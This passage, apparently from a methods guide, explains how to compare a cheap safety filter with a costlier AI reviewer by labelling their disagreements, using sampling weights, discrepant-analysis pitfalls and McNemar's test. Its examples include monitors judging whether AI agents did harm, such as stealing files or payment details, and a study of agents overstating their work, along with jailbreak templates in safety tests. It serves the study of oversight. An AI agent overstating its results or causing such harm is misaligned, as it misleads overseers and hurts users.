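where *s* is the rate at which the costlier mechanism disagrees with itself and *d* is the rate at which it disagrees with the baseline. For the team this is 1.2% / 6%, or 20%. If *s* were as large as *d*, half the disagreements would disappear, exactly as if the baseline were just another run of the costlier mechanism. That makes *s* the floor against which to read *d*. (The formula assumes two possible verdicts and a baseline that always gives the same one.)

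Because of the even split, the team can also estimate the total number of changes by rerunning the reviewer on only the 3,000 disagreements, counting how many disappear, and doubling that number. The team should still keep the unstable cases in the test. If the deployed reviewer will judge each request once, its unstable verdicts are part of its performance.

How often a rerun gives a different result varies so much between tasks that a team cannot use someone else's figure. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2% of outcomes on individual prompts changed in a rerun, though the two chatbots compared were chosen because they were almost evenly matched. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a judge decided eight times per case whether an AI agent had overstated its work, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of 774 cases. Small models built for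 quick decisions may be steadier. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), four of five such models gave identical decisions on all 50 repeated items, and the fifth did so on 96%.

Such noise affects individual cases much more than totals. Ayyagari found that rerunning Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed which chatbots beat the reference model overall. A team can therefore often trust its balance of wins and losses even when it can't say why the reviewer flagged a particular request. Harmless changes in wording can add more variation. When Weng and colleagues rewrote policies without changing their meaning, up to 9.1% of verdicts changed beyond those that reruns alone would change.

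#### Churn in trained mechanisms

A probe or guard model may give the same verdict on a case every time and still contain noise, because training involves random choices. For a trained mechanism, the equivalent of a second run is therefore a second training run. Engineers call the changes in verdicts between training runs "prediction churn". *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) proposes a floor much like the one above, under which two versions of a model should differ at least as much as two retrains of the same version. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that churn on a case becomes less likely as the models' confidence rises, so it should be concentrated near the threshold.

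*Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defines churn as the expected percentage of cases on which two models differ. The paper is about updating a classifier, but its main example applies equally well to a baseline and a costlier mechanism. If one classifier is 90% accurate and the other 91%, churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%. At 1%, the better classifier is right every time the two disagree, and ten labels are enough to establish that it is better. At 19%, it is right in only ten of every nineteen disagreements, and the tester needs almost 1,000 labels to reach the same conclusion. Noise in either mechanism pushes churn towards the top of this range, so the test needs more labels.

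### Finding disagreements when they are rare

An ordinary labelled test set may contain hardly any disagreements. Cormier and colleagues give the example of a change that affects 0.1% of cases, which means ten differences in a test set of 10,000. They say engineers commonly solve this by running both classifiers on as many as a billion unlabelled examples and labelling only the cases where the predictions differ.

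Collecting disagreements works best when predictions are almost free, but running a language-model reviewer costs money. The judge in Young's experiment cost about half a cent per case, so a million cases would cost nearly $5,000. That may still be cheaper than paying people to label thousands of cases on which both mechanisms agree.

#### Looking for the largest differences

If there are too many disagreements to label, one option is to label only the most extreme. The idea comes from vision research. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) describes a method designed to compare two models of human perception with as few human judgements as possible. The method changes an image to make one model's output as high or as low as possible while keeping the other's fixed. People then look at the two extremes. If they easily see a difference, the model that gave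 both images the same output is wrong. The procedure then repeats with the models' roles reversed.

Their simplest example compares two models of the contrast between a bright square and a darker background. In the first, contrast depends on the difference in brightness. In the second, it depends on that difference divided by the background's brightness. Suppose brightness can range from 10 to 100. A square of 30 on a background of 10 and a square of 100 on a background of 80 both differ by 20, so the first model predicts equal contrast. The second predicts contrasts of 2 and 0.25. If a viewer sees much stronger contrast in the first pair, that single comparison refutes the difference model.

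Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, adapted the method to image classifiers by searching for existing images instead of creating new ones. They ran eleven classifiers on 168,000 unlabelled photographs and, for each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, selected the 30 photographs on which the two predictions were furthest apart in meaning. "Chihuahua" and "watermelon", for example, counted as further apart than two breeds of dog. Five volunteers labelled the resulting 1,650 images, and exactly one of the two classifiers was right on 53.5% of them. Two classifiers with almost identical accuracy on the standard test (73.36% and 73.31%) came ninth and eleventh in the resulting ranking.

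Taking only the largest differences can produce many copies of the same failure. In a safety test, one jailbreak template (a reusable wrapper for harmful requests) might fill the whole list. Wang and colleagues limited how many images could share a predicted label. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) used the method to compare chatbots in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, and penalised each candidate instruction for similarity to those already selected.

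*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a safety mechanism, the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training by how much people would like them. Luo and colleagues selected 450 cases of extreme disagreement among ten reward models and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which was right. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one on a standard benchmark. The bottom model agreed with Claude on only 24.9% of its cases. Those were the cases where it differed most from a rival, so the figure does not show how often it is wrong on ordinary cases, which the method leaves out.

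Selecting extremes therefore helps show how a mechanism fails, but it gives a poor estimate of how often. Wang and Simoncelli present their method as a complement to conventional testing, partly because it can refute a model but never prove one correct.

#### Sampling so that the rates can be recovered

Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2012), in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, solve the problem of rates by drawing cases at random, but with unequal chances that the tester knows. They consider a baseline and a challenger, a large pool of unlabelled cases, and a fixed budget for labels. If a case *x* makes up a share *p*(*x*) of the traffic and the tester draws it with probability *q*(*x*), its label gets the weight

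*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

so a case that the tester was unlikely to draw counts for more. With these weights, estimated error rates approach the true ones as the sample grows, provided that every kind of case in the traffic has some chance of selection.

They then derive the *q* most likely to reveal which model is better. When there are only two verdicts, this *q* gives every disagreement roughly the same chance of being drawn and each agreed case a much smaller chance, proportional to the expected difference in accuracy. A simpler version, which draws uniformly from the disagreements alone, worked almost as well in their experiments. Active comparison needed between 60% and over 90% fewer labels than random sampling from the whole pool.

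In the simple version, the team could label 300 of the 3,000 disagreements. If 170 are wins and 130 are losses, the estimated gain in accuracy is 3% × (170 − 130) / 300, or 0.4 percentage points. To find 300 disagreements by sampling requests at random, the team would have to label about 10,000 of them.

Estimating recall and false positive rates also requires labels from cases where the mechanism and the baseline agree. The team might divide its traffic into four groups, according to whether each of the two flagged the case, and label a random sample from each group. Each labeled case is then weighted by the size of its group divided by the number of cases labeled in that group.

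| Group | Requests | Labelled | Harmful in sample | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only reviewer flags | 1,400 | 350 | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Only filter flags | 1,600 | 400 | 25 | 4 | 100 |
| Both flag | 1,080 | 180 | 100 | 6 | 600 |
| Neither flags | 95,920 | 1,000 | 1 | 95.9 | 96 |

With the weights, the reviewer's estimated recall is 80% and its estimated false positive rate is 1.7%, both of which are correct. A team that counted labels without weighting them would report a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 22%.

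The weights cannot make up for a lack of data, however. The single harmful request in the last group represents 96 others. If the sample had contained none, the estimated recall would be 89%, and with two it would be 73%. The comparison between the mechanisms is much more reliable, because both missed the requests in that group, so the ratio of their recalls doesn't depend on how many there were.

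Statisticians have since refined these methods. *Active Testing* (2021) criticises an earlier method by Sawade and colleagues for drawing the same case more than once, which wastes effort in a finite pool, and offers an estimator that avoids the repeats. Its advantage shrinks as the pool grows. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) is part of a newer line of work that uses a model's guesses at the labels to help decide which cases a person should check, while keeping the confidence intervals valid.

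### Deciding which traffic to draw from

Weights can recover the rates only for the traffic in the pool. Suppose the team runs its two mechanisms on 10,000 prompts from an attack test, half of them harmful, and each mechanism behaves as it did before on both harmful and harmless cases. The change in the proportion of harmful cases alone lowers the agreement rate from 97% to about 84% and raises the share of disagreements that are wins from 57% to 66%.

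Attackers adapt their requests to avoid detection by the mechanism they face. If they practised against the filter, the test will be full of requests that the filter misses, and the reviewer will beat the filter more often than it might have if they had practised against the reviewer. A fair attack test gives attackers equal time against each mechanism.

Ordinary traffic is the only good source for the false positive rate that users will experience, but it contains few harmful requests and perhaps none of the most dangerous kinds. Synthetic cases can fill these gaps, but the program that generates them also has limits. Liu and colleagues point out that an image generator's safety filters may suppress severe content, leaving only milder cases in the test. It is best to report a separate disagreement set for each of the three sources, because a pooled figure would depend on how many cases the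 team took from each.

### Are disagreements harder to label?

People may also disagree about the cases on which two mechanisms disagree, which would make the labels least reliable where the test needs them. Liu and colleagues checked this with synthetic advertising images. They took 100 images from a process guided by disagreement between models and 100 from a process that did not use it. Two experts trained on the policy labelled all 200 without knowing which process an image came from or any model's output for it.

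The experts disagreed on 24 of the 100 disagreement-guided images and on 17 of the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 18 percentage points, so the study doesn't establish whether experts disagree more often on disagreement-guided images. If the true difference is seven points, a study would need roughly 500 images in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

The disagreements also differ in kind from those between a filter and a reviewer. Liu and colleagues selected an image when three raters unanimously contradicted the target model or when the raters split among themselves. The raters were separate calls to the same model, so a split is closer to a mechanism disagreeing with itself than with a baseline. In one run of 392 proposed images, 38 of the 45 disagreements were splits.

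Trained experts with a written policy disagreed on about one image in six even when nobody had selected the images for difficulty, so a single person's label will often be too unreliable to decide a win or a loss.

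## Finding out which mechanism was right

When single labels are this unreliable, the usual remedy is to use more labellers. If each labeller is wrong on 10% of cases and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong on only 2.8%. The third labeller only needs to review the 18% of cases where the first two disagree. But voting doesn't correct mistakes that the labellers share, for instance because all three misread the same clause of the policy.

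Some cases have no right answer, because the policy doesn't cover them or important context is missing. Labellers need an "undecidable" option for these, or they will guess and the team will count each guess as a win or a loss. The option matters even more if the adjudicator is a language model. In the tutoring experiment by Cohn and colleagues, the models gave that answer only about half as often as people did.

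Suppose the team labels 300 disagreements and gets 150 wins, 110 losses and 40 undecidable cases. Dropping the 40 means assuming they would have split like the rest. Calculating the margin twice, once with all 40 as losses and once with all 40 as wins, is safer. The margin then lies between 0 and 80, so the reviewer might have no advantage. More labels of the same kind won't narrow that range much, but a clearer policy might.

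### Hiding the verdicts from the labellers

A labeller who knows that the expensive reviewer flagged a request may defer to it or be eager to prove it wrong. The team should therefore remove both verdicts, both scores and any written explanation from each case, and shuffle the cases, before anyone labels them. It should also write down the labelling rules before it sees any results.

Explanations can do harm even if the labeller doesn't trust them. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) gave a language model tools for inspecting a computer while an AI agent worked on it, and asked the model whether the agent had done harm. The model made an average of 24.1 tool calls per episode. When it also received the record of the agent's reasoning and actions, it made 12.6 with the same budget, and its calls to gather evidence fell from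 18.5 to 7.4. The experiment tested a judge, not an adjudicator, but an adjudicator who starts with somebody else's account of a case could easily investigate less too.

The team should also mix in cases on which the two mechanisms agreed. In the running example, only 300 of the 3,000 disagreements are harmful. A labeller who knows that the mechanisms disagreed on every case might expect closer to half to be harmful, and so label too many borderline requests as harmful. The extra cases should include some that both mechanisms flagged and some that both passed. If the team draws them at random, it can reuse the labels in its audit of shared failures. Repeating a few cases under new numbers shows how often a labeller contradicts an earlier answer.

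Blinding is rarely complete. If the filter is a list of forbidden words, a reviewer who sees a question about how to kill a frozen computer program can tell that the filter flagged it.

### An adjudicator that is related to one of the mechanisms

Suppose the two mechanisms disagree on 100 cases and each is right in 50. The adjudicator sides with the costlier mechanism in all 50 cases that mechanism got right, but also in 20 of the 50 it got wrong, because the adjudicator makes some of the same mistakes. The team will report 70 wins and 30 losses for a mechanism that is no more accurate than the baseline. Labelling ten times as many disagreements would not help, because the team would then report 700 wins and 300 losses, which would make the same wrong result look more convincing.

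To generalise, let *w* be the true share of wins, *a* the share of losses that the adjudicator wrongly counts as wins, and *b* the share of wins that it wrongly counts as losses. Then

reported share of wins = *w*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *w*)*a*

In the example, *w* is 0.5, *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0, so the reported share is 0.7. With the same adjudicator, the reported share exceeds one half whenever *w* is above one sixth, so a mechanism that was wrong in four out of every five disagreements would still appear to be right in most of them.

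An unrelated adjudicator that makes just as many mistakes distorts the result much less. If it is wrong on 20% of cases in each direction, the formula becomes 0.2 + 0.6*w*. A true share of 50% still comes out as 50%, and a true share of 70% comes out as 62%. Such errors make a real difference look smaller, but they don't create or reverse one.

In principle the team could correct for the bias by solving the formula for *w*:

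*w* = (reported share − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

This requires knowing *a* and *b*, which the team can estimate by having trusted experts relabel a random sample of the disagreements. The sample has to be large. If the experts relabel 50 cases and find 25 losses, *a* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. With a reported share of 70%, the true share could then be anywhere from about 63% down to 25%.

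It is better to choose an adjudicator at the start that is unrelated to either mechanism. Using a model from the same developer is a risk, because such models' errors tend to overlap. An adjudicator can also be related to a mechanism through shared instructions, training labels or evidence. The least independent choice is to run one of the two mechanisms again. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, warns in its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests that retesting with either original test provides no useful information about performance.

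### Presuming that the agreed cases are correct

Medical laboratories faced a related problem in the 1990s, when they began to use tests that detect an infection by copying the pathogen's DNA. To evaluate such a test, they compared it with an imperfect older method. If only the new test was positive, it might have found an infection that the older method missed or given a false positive. Many researchers used a third test, the resolver, to settle these disagreements. They then corrected the older method's results wherever the resolver contradicted them, and calculated the new test's sensitivity and specificity from the corrected table. This procedure is called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution.

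Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, pointed out that the resulting estimates are too high, even if the resolver is never wrong. Researchers had used the method for several chlamydia tests, and Hadgu recommended that they stop. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, calculated the size of the bias and found that it usually favours the new test. Miller (1998) also criticised the method, in *Bias in discrepant analysis: when two wrongs don't make a right*.

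The two wrongs are the cases in which both tests make the same mistake. The FDA's guidance has an invented example with 220 people, of whom 51 have the disease:

| New test | Older test | People | Of whom have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The tests disagree on nine people. A perfect resolver shows that the new test is right in eight of these cases and the older test in one. Discrepant analysis changes the older test's result in the eight cases and leaves the 211 agreed results as they are. In the corrected table, 46 people seem to have the disease and the new test finds 45 of them, a sensitivity of 97.8%. It actually finds 44 of the 51 people who have the disease, or 86.3%. The procedure counts six sick people as healthy because both tests missed them, and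 one healthy person as sick because both tests were positive.

The agreement rate also rises, from 95.9% to 99.5%. It can't fall, because the procedure can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. The FDA calls the method "just a more complicated wrong solution" and notes that even resolving the disagreements with a coin flip would improve agreement.

The chatbot team could make the same mistake with its 100,000 requests. If it labels the 3,000 disagreements perfectly and assumes the other 97,000 verdicts are correct, it will count 1,380 harmful requests, of which the reviewer caught 1,280. The reviewer's recall will appear to be 93%, when it is actually 80%. The filter's recall will also appear too high, at 86% instead of 70%, so the two will seem to differ by seven points instead of ten.

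*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis, but it is still used in some form. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, the investigators retested 62 disagreements, could not resolve 34 of them, and reported that agreement on positive results had "improved" to 95.3%. The investigators in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* were more careful. A third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements and with the older one in 31. The investigators reported the split, wrote that it didn't establish which result was correct, and left the original results unchanged.

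### What the labels identify

None of this undermines the count of wins and losses, because errors that both mechanisms make cancel out. In the FDA's example, the new test classifies 212 people correctly and the older test 205. The difference of seven people, or 3.2 percentage points, equals the eight wins minus the one loss.

Yet the FDA also writes that resolving the disagreements can show which test is right more often, but not how much more. Both statements are true because they are about different quantities. The disagreements give the exact difference in accuracy among these 220 people, but not the ratio of the error rates. In the disagreements alone, the older test made eight errors for every one by the new test, but when the errors both tests made are included, the ratio is fifteen to eight. The difference in accuracy also may not hold in another population. If the disease were rarer,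 the balance between the two kinds of disagreement would change.

If the team has labelled only disagreements, it can't calculate even the difference in recall. It would know that the reviewer caught 100 more harmful requests than the filter, because the reviewer alone caught 200 and the filter alone caught 100. But it would also need to know that there were 1,000 harmful requests in total to calculate that the reviewer's recall was ten percentage points higher.

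A second batch of labels helps a good deal. If the team also labels every request that both mechanisms flagged, it knows how many harmful requests each one caught, 800 and 700. The total number of harmful requests cancels from the ratio of their recalls:

recall of reviewer / recall of filter = 800 / 700 ≈ 1.14

The number of harmless requests also cancels, so the reviewer's false positive rate is 1,680 / 1,980, or 85%, of the filter's. Nobody has to look at the 95,920 requests that both mechanisms passed.

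| Cases with correct labels | What the team can calculate |
|---|---|
| Disagreements only | Difference in accuracy, in number of catches and in number of false alarms |
| Also the cases that both flagged | Ratio of the two recalls, ratio of the two false positive rates, share of each mechanism's flags that are correct |
| Also a random sample of the cases that both passed | An estimate of each mechanism's own recall and false positive rate |

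Screening researchers have used the middle row since the 1980s because they cannot ethically biopsy thousands of apparently healthy people. Bossuyt and colleagues describe a study that compared a smear test for cervical disease with a swab that women took themselves. Only women who were positive on at least one test had the follow-up examination, so the study could compare the two tests but could not give the sensitivity or specificity of either. Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997) confirm in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* that researchers cannot estimate these rates without bias unless they also check people who are negative on both tests.

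A percentage is easier to explain than a ratio, which makes it tempting to report absolute rates as well. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* used this design with three tests and planned for more than 25,500 women. The investigators reported absolute rates too, arguing that a woman who was negative on all three tests had almost no chance of disease. That argument may be sound for three tests that include both a look at the cells and a search for the virus, but it would be much weaker for three language models that learned from similar text.

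### A ledger of disagreements between two judges

Setia and colleagues recorded every disagreement between two ways of judging whether an AI agent had done harm. The baseline here is the trajectory judge, which reads the agent's instructions, actions and closing message in a single model call. The costlier mechanism is the state judge, which inspects the files, screens or websites that the agent worked on, without seeing the agent's account. Both use the same underlying model and the same definition of harm.

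They compared the two judges on episodes from three sources. In the first, an agent with command-line access stole or damaged files on a test machine. The second involved a web browser and harms such as the theft of payment details. The third was OS-Harm, a public set of 150 recorded episodes in which an agent operates a desktop computer. The ledger divides disagreements into four cells, based on which judge reported harm and whether the harm was real.

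| Source | Judged by both | Agreed | Real harm, only state judge | Real harm, only trajectory judge | False alarm, only state judge | False alarm, only trajectory judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 45 | 32 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Browser | 49 | 33 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OS-Harm, DeepSeek as judge | 147 | 123 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| OS-Harm, GPT-4.1 as judge | 75 | 56 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

On the file system, the state judge was right in 11 of 13 disagreements, which raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. In the browser, it was right in all 16. On OS-Harm with the DeepSeek model, it was right in only 7 of 24, which lowered accuracy by almost 7 percentage points. It also did worse on OS-Harm with GPT-4.1. The two judges agreed most often, on 84% of episodes, in one of the comparisons where the state judge did worse.

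Setia and colleagues also give a pooled total of 72 disagreements, but warn that it counts OS-Harm twice. Without the GPT-4.1 row, the total is 53. Even without the double count, it is better to keep the sources separate. All but one of the file-system episodes, for example, were harmful, so there was almost no opportunity for a false alarm.

The sources also differ in their adjudicators. The OS-Harm labels came from people who had read the agent's record, the same kind of evidence that the trajectory judge reads. For the other two sources, a program inspected the machine or the browser directly, much as the state judge does. In each case, the judge that used the same kind of evidence as the adjudicator did better. This may not be bias, because eight of the ten real harms that only the trajectory judge caught were OS-Harm episodes in which the agent had complied with a harmful instruction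 without changing the computer, so the state judge had nothing to find. But the effects of the harms and the adjudicators can't be separated using these counts. A better test would have people judge every episode using both kinds of evidence.

#### Abstentions that look like disagreements

The state judge could also decline to give a verdict when it lacked the evidence it needed, and it did so on 26 of the 75 browser episodes. Checking only whether the two verdicts were identical would count these as 26 extra disagreements, so Setia and colleagues excluded them by comparing the judges only where both gave a verdict.

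That is the right way to build the ledger, but it makes the state judge look better than it would be as a product. All 26 episodes on which it abstained were harmless, and the trajectory judge had correctly passed every one. A company that deployed the state judge would have to decide how to handle abstentions. Treating them as passes would leave the state judge with 16 wins and no losses, while treating them as flags would add 26 losses. The FDA recommends a similar pair of calculations for medical tests with unclear results, counting those results once as positive and once as negative.

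#### A label that may be wrong

One of the two file-system harms that only the trajectory judge caught is doubtful. The agent allegedly tampered with the hosts file, which tells a computer where to find websites, but the state judge reported that the false entries were there before the agent started. The adjudicating program had also recorded "hosts already poisoned", so its check could not establish whether the agent had added them. Setia and colleagues kept the case in the count and explained the problem.

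If the label is wrong and the agent did no harm, the case becomes a false alarm by the trajectory judge, and the state judge's record changes from 11 wins and 2 losses to 12 and 1. A single label can halve the losses, which is a good reason to publish the disagreements one by one, as Setia and colleagues did, so that readers can check the cases that matter most. Setia and colleagues ran the judges only once, so some of the disagreements could also be noise.

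### When only the outcome can decide

For some questions, no expert can supply a label. Two methods may disagree about whether a cancer patient needs chemotherapy, and examining the patient won't settle it. The only way to find out is to treat some patients by one method and some by the other, and wait to see how they do.

The MINDACT trial did this for early breast cancer (Cardoso, van 't Veer and colleagues, 2016, *70-Gene Signature as an Aid to Treatment Decisions in Early-Stage Breast Cancer*). It enrolled 6,693 women and estimated each woman's risk twice, once from clinical features such as tumour size and once from the activity of 70 genes in the tumour. Women with two low estimates had no chemotherapy, and doctors recommended it to those with two high estimates. The estimates disagreed for 2,142 women, or 32%, and the researchers chose at random which estimate to follow for each of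 them.

Randomising the rest would have been pointless for this comparison, since both methods would have given them the same treatment. The logic is the same as for accuracy. If two methods lead to different treatment for a share *d* of patients, then

difference in outcomes for everyone = *d* × difference among those patients

The most important group was the 1,550 women with high clinical but low genomic risk. The investigators had decided in advance to consider omitting chemotherapy safe if, among the women in this group who went without it, the share alive and free of distant metastases after five years was convincingly above 92%. The share was 94.7% (95% interval 92.5% to 96.2%), which met their criterion. Following the genomic test would spare 46% of the women at high clinical risk from chemotherapy.

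The corresponding share among women who did have chemotherapy was 1.5 percentage points higher, but the trial was too small to show whether that difference was real. Spread over all 6,693 women, it would come to about a third of a percentage point. But after eight years the difference had grown to 2.6 points, with 92.0% for women who had chemotherapy and 89.4% for those who didn't. Among women with the most common type of tumour, it was 5.0 points for those aged 50 or younger and 0.2 points for older women. The age comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that the clinical estimate may have been right more often for younger women.

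The trial also could not show whether the two methods were right when they agreed. Some of the women with two high scores may have had chemotherapy they didn't need, but the trial couldn't detect this because none of them were assigned to go without it.

A chatbot team could copy the design when the two mechanisms disagree about something low-stakes, such as whether a message is spam. It would choose at random which verdict to follow and then count complaints. The team could not do this for requests that might help someone build a weapon.

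### Outcomes that nobody observes

Ordinary court cases provide a large record of disagreements between people and a simple algorithm. In many American courts, a program estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. The judge sees the estimate and can override it. Researchers can check who was right by looking at what the defendant did next, but only if the defendant was released.

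Suppose a judge overrides the algorithm 100 times, releasing 50 people it would have detained and detaining 50 it would have released. Of the 50 released, 15 miss court or commit a crime, so the judge was right about 35 and the algorithm about 15. Nobody knows what the 50 detained people would have done if released. The judge could have been right about all of them or none, so the judge was right in somewhere between 35 and 85 of the 100 cases.

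Estimating what detained defendants would have done from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records can be misleading. The judge may have detained someone because of a fact missing from the database, such as a threat made in court, so the detained defendants could be more dangerous than the released defendants they are compared with.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reduce this problem by using the way courts assign cases. If cases reach judges more or less at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have detained, and how those people behave after release provides information about the missing outcomes. The method still has to extrapolate to people whom even lenient judges detain. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than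 the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10%, whom a single average over all the judges would have hidden, did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic recent events.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment instead. They randomized whether the judge would see the algorithm's recommendation in each case. This let them compare the judge's errors with and without the algorithm, even though many outcomes were missing.

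Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 100 commit a crime and 600 don't. With it, the judge releases 720, of whom 110 commit a crime and 610 don't. That is 10 more errors of the first kind, releasing someone dangerous. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge released 10 more of them in the second group, so about 10 fewer should have been wrongly detained. We can estimate this difference without knowing how many people were wrongly detained in either group, just as we can find the difference in accuracy without knowing the number of shared failures.

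In the actual experiment, showing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the algorithm made the decisions alone. The data give only a range for this, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained in both groups. They concluded that the algorithm alone would do worse than the judge. This study and the other one involved different courts and algorithms, so each result could be right for its own setting, even though they seem to conflict.

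A safety filter that blocks requests creates the same gap, since a blocked request never gets an answer to examine. But developers, unlike courts, can send the blocked request to a copy of the chatbot, keep the answer from the user, and have labellers judge it. For an AI agent, they can run the blocked action on a copy of the computer. That will show whether the agent would have deleted the files, but not what a customer would have done after receiving an email from it.

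## Testing the difference and weighing it against the cost

Suppose the team has labelled nine disagreements and the reviewer was right in eight of them. Even a reviewer no better than the filter would sometimes do this well by luck. Researchers use McNemar's test to calculate how often that would happen. *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947) introduced the test.

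If neither mechanism is more accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to be a win or a loss, like the toss of a coin. Nine tosses can fall in 2⁹ = 512 ways. One of them has nine wins and nine have exactly eight, so the chance of eight or more is 10/512. Doubling this, to allow for results just as lopsided in the filter's favour, gives a p-value of 0.039. In general,

p = 2 × [ C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*) ] / 2ⁿ

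where *n* is the number of disagreements, *k* is the smaller of the two counts, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. (If wins and losses are equal, p is 1.) By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. Five wins and no losses give 2/32, or 0.063, and six wins and no losses give 0.031. With fewer than six disagreements, then, this version of the test can't reach significance however they split.

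The formula uses only the cases where the mechanisms disagreed. Eight wins and one loss give a p-value of 0.039 whether the team ran 100 requests or a million, but seven more correct verdicts are a large gain in 100 requests and a negligible one in a million. The test only helps establish which mechanism is better, so the team has to work out separately whether the difference is big enough to matter.

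For larger counts there is a simpler approximation:

*z* = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses)

A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to p below 0.05. The team labelled 300 of its 3,000 disagreements and found 170 wins and 130 losses, which gives a *z* of 2.3 and a p of 0.02.

The two versions can differ noticeably. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children whose airways doctors tested before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children got worse and one got better. The exact formula gives p = 0.070 and the approximation gives 0.034. The paper recommends a compromise called mid-p, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Here it gives 0.039. In 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, mid-p's false positive rate never exceeded 5%. The exact version's rate never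 exceeded 3.7%, so it is stricter than it needs to be. Under mid-p, five wins and no losses are enough for significance at the 5% level.

The exact test gives p = 0.02 for the state judge's 11 wins and 2 losses on the file system in the ledger that Setia and colleagues published. If the one doubtful label is wrong and the score is 12 to 1, p falls to 0.003. The same judge's 7 wins and 17 losses on OS-Harm give p = 0.06, so the evidence that it does worse there is weaker than the evidence that it does better on the file system.

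### How many cases the test needs

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applies a standard sample-size formula to comparisons of language models on the same questions. To have an 80% chance of getting p below 0.05, a tester needs

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

cases, where δ is the true difference in accuracy and σ² is the variance of the difference on a single case. Here 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. A win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and an agreement as 0, so σ² is *d* − δ², where *d* is the share of cases on which the mechanisms disagree. Since δ² is usually tiny, the formula simplifies to

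disagreements needed ≈ 7.85 / (share of wins − share of losses)²

| Share of disagreements that are wins | Disagreements needed | Cases needed at 97% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22 | 700 |
| 70% | 49 | 1,600 |
| 60% | 196 | 6,500 |
| 55% | 785 | 26,000 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 164,000 |

In the team's full set of 3,000 disagreements, 57% are wins, which requires about 440 labels. With 300 labels, the team had only a 64% chance of a significant result, so it was a little lucky to get one. When planning a test, the team should enter the smallest gain that would justify the cost into the formula. The gain it hopes for will usually be larger, which would make the test too small.

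Two of Kotawala's comparisons had too few questions to settle which model was better. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 questions, the models Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B disagreed about 544, of which Gemma got 295 right and Llama 249. The approximate test gives p = 0.049 and the exact test 0.054, so whether Gemma is "significantly" better depends on the test used. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 20,000 questions. On another benchmark, Winogrande, two models disagreed on 241 questions and split them 121 to 120. The formula gives 2.4 million as the number of questions needed to detect that gap, which Kotawala says to read as "far beyond resolution" and not as a precise budget. Overall, 11 of 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard had too few questions to resolve the gap they displayed.

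Online calculators can give the wrong sample size because many are designed for two separate groups of cases. Kotawala tried five tools on an example that needs 1,028 paired cases. With three of them, a user who applied the usual correction for pairing would have got 515. Checking the result after every batch also increases the number of cases needed. On one benchmark, a threshold that stays valid however often the tester checks required 2.15 times as many.

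### Repeated and related cases

All these calculations assume that each disagreement is a separate piece of evidence. If the reviewer's eight wins all came from rewordings of one jailbreak, the team's evidence is closer to one win and one loss.

The usual correction divides the number of cases by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the average number of cases in a group and *r* measures how similar the win-or-loss results are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For 300 disagreements from 30 jailbreak templates, ten from each, and an *r* of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 300 disagreements are then worth about 55 independent ones.

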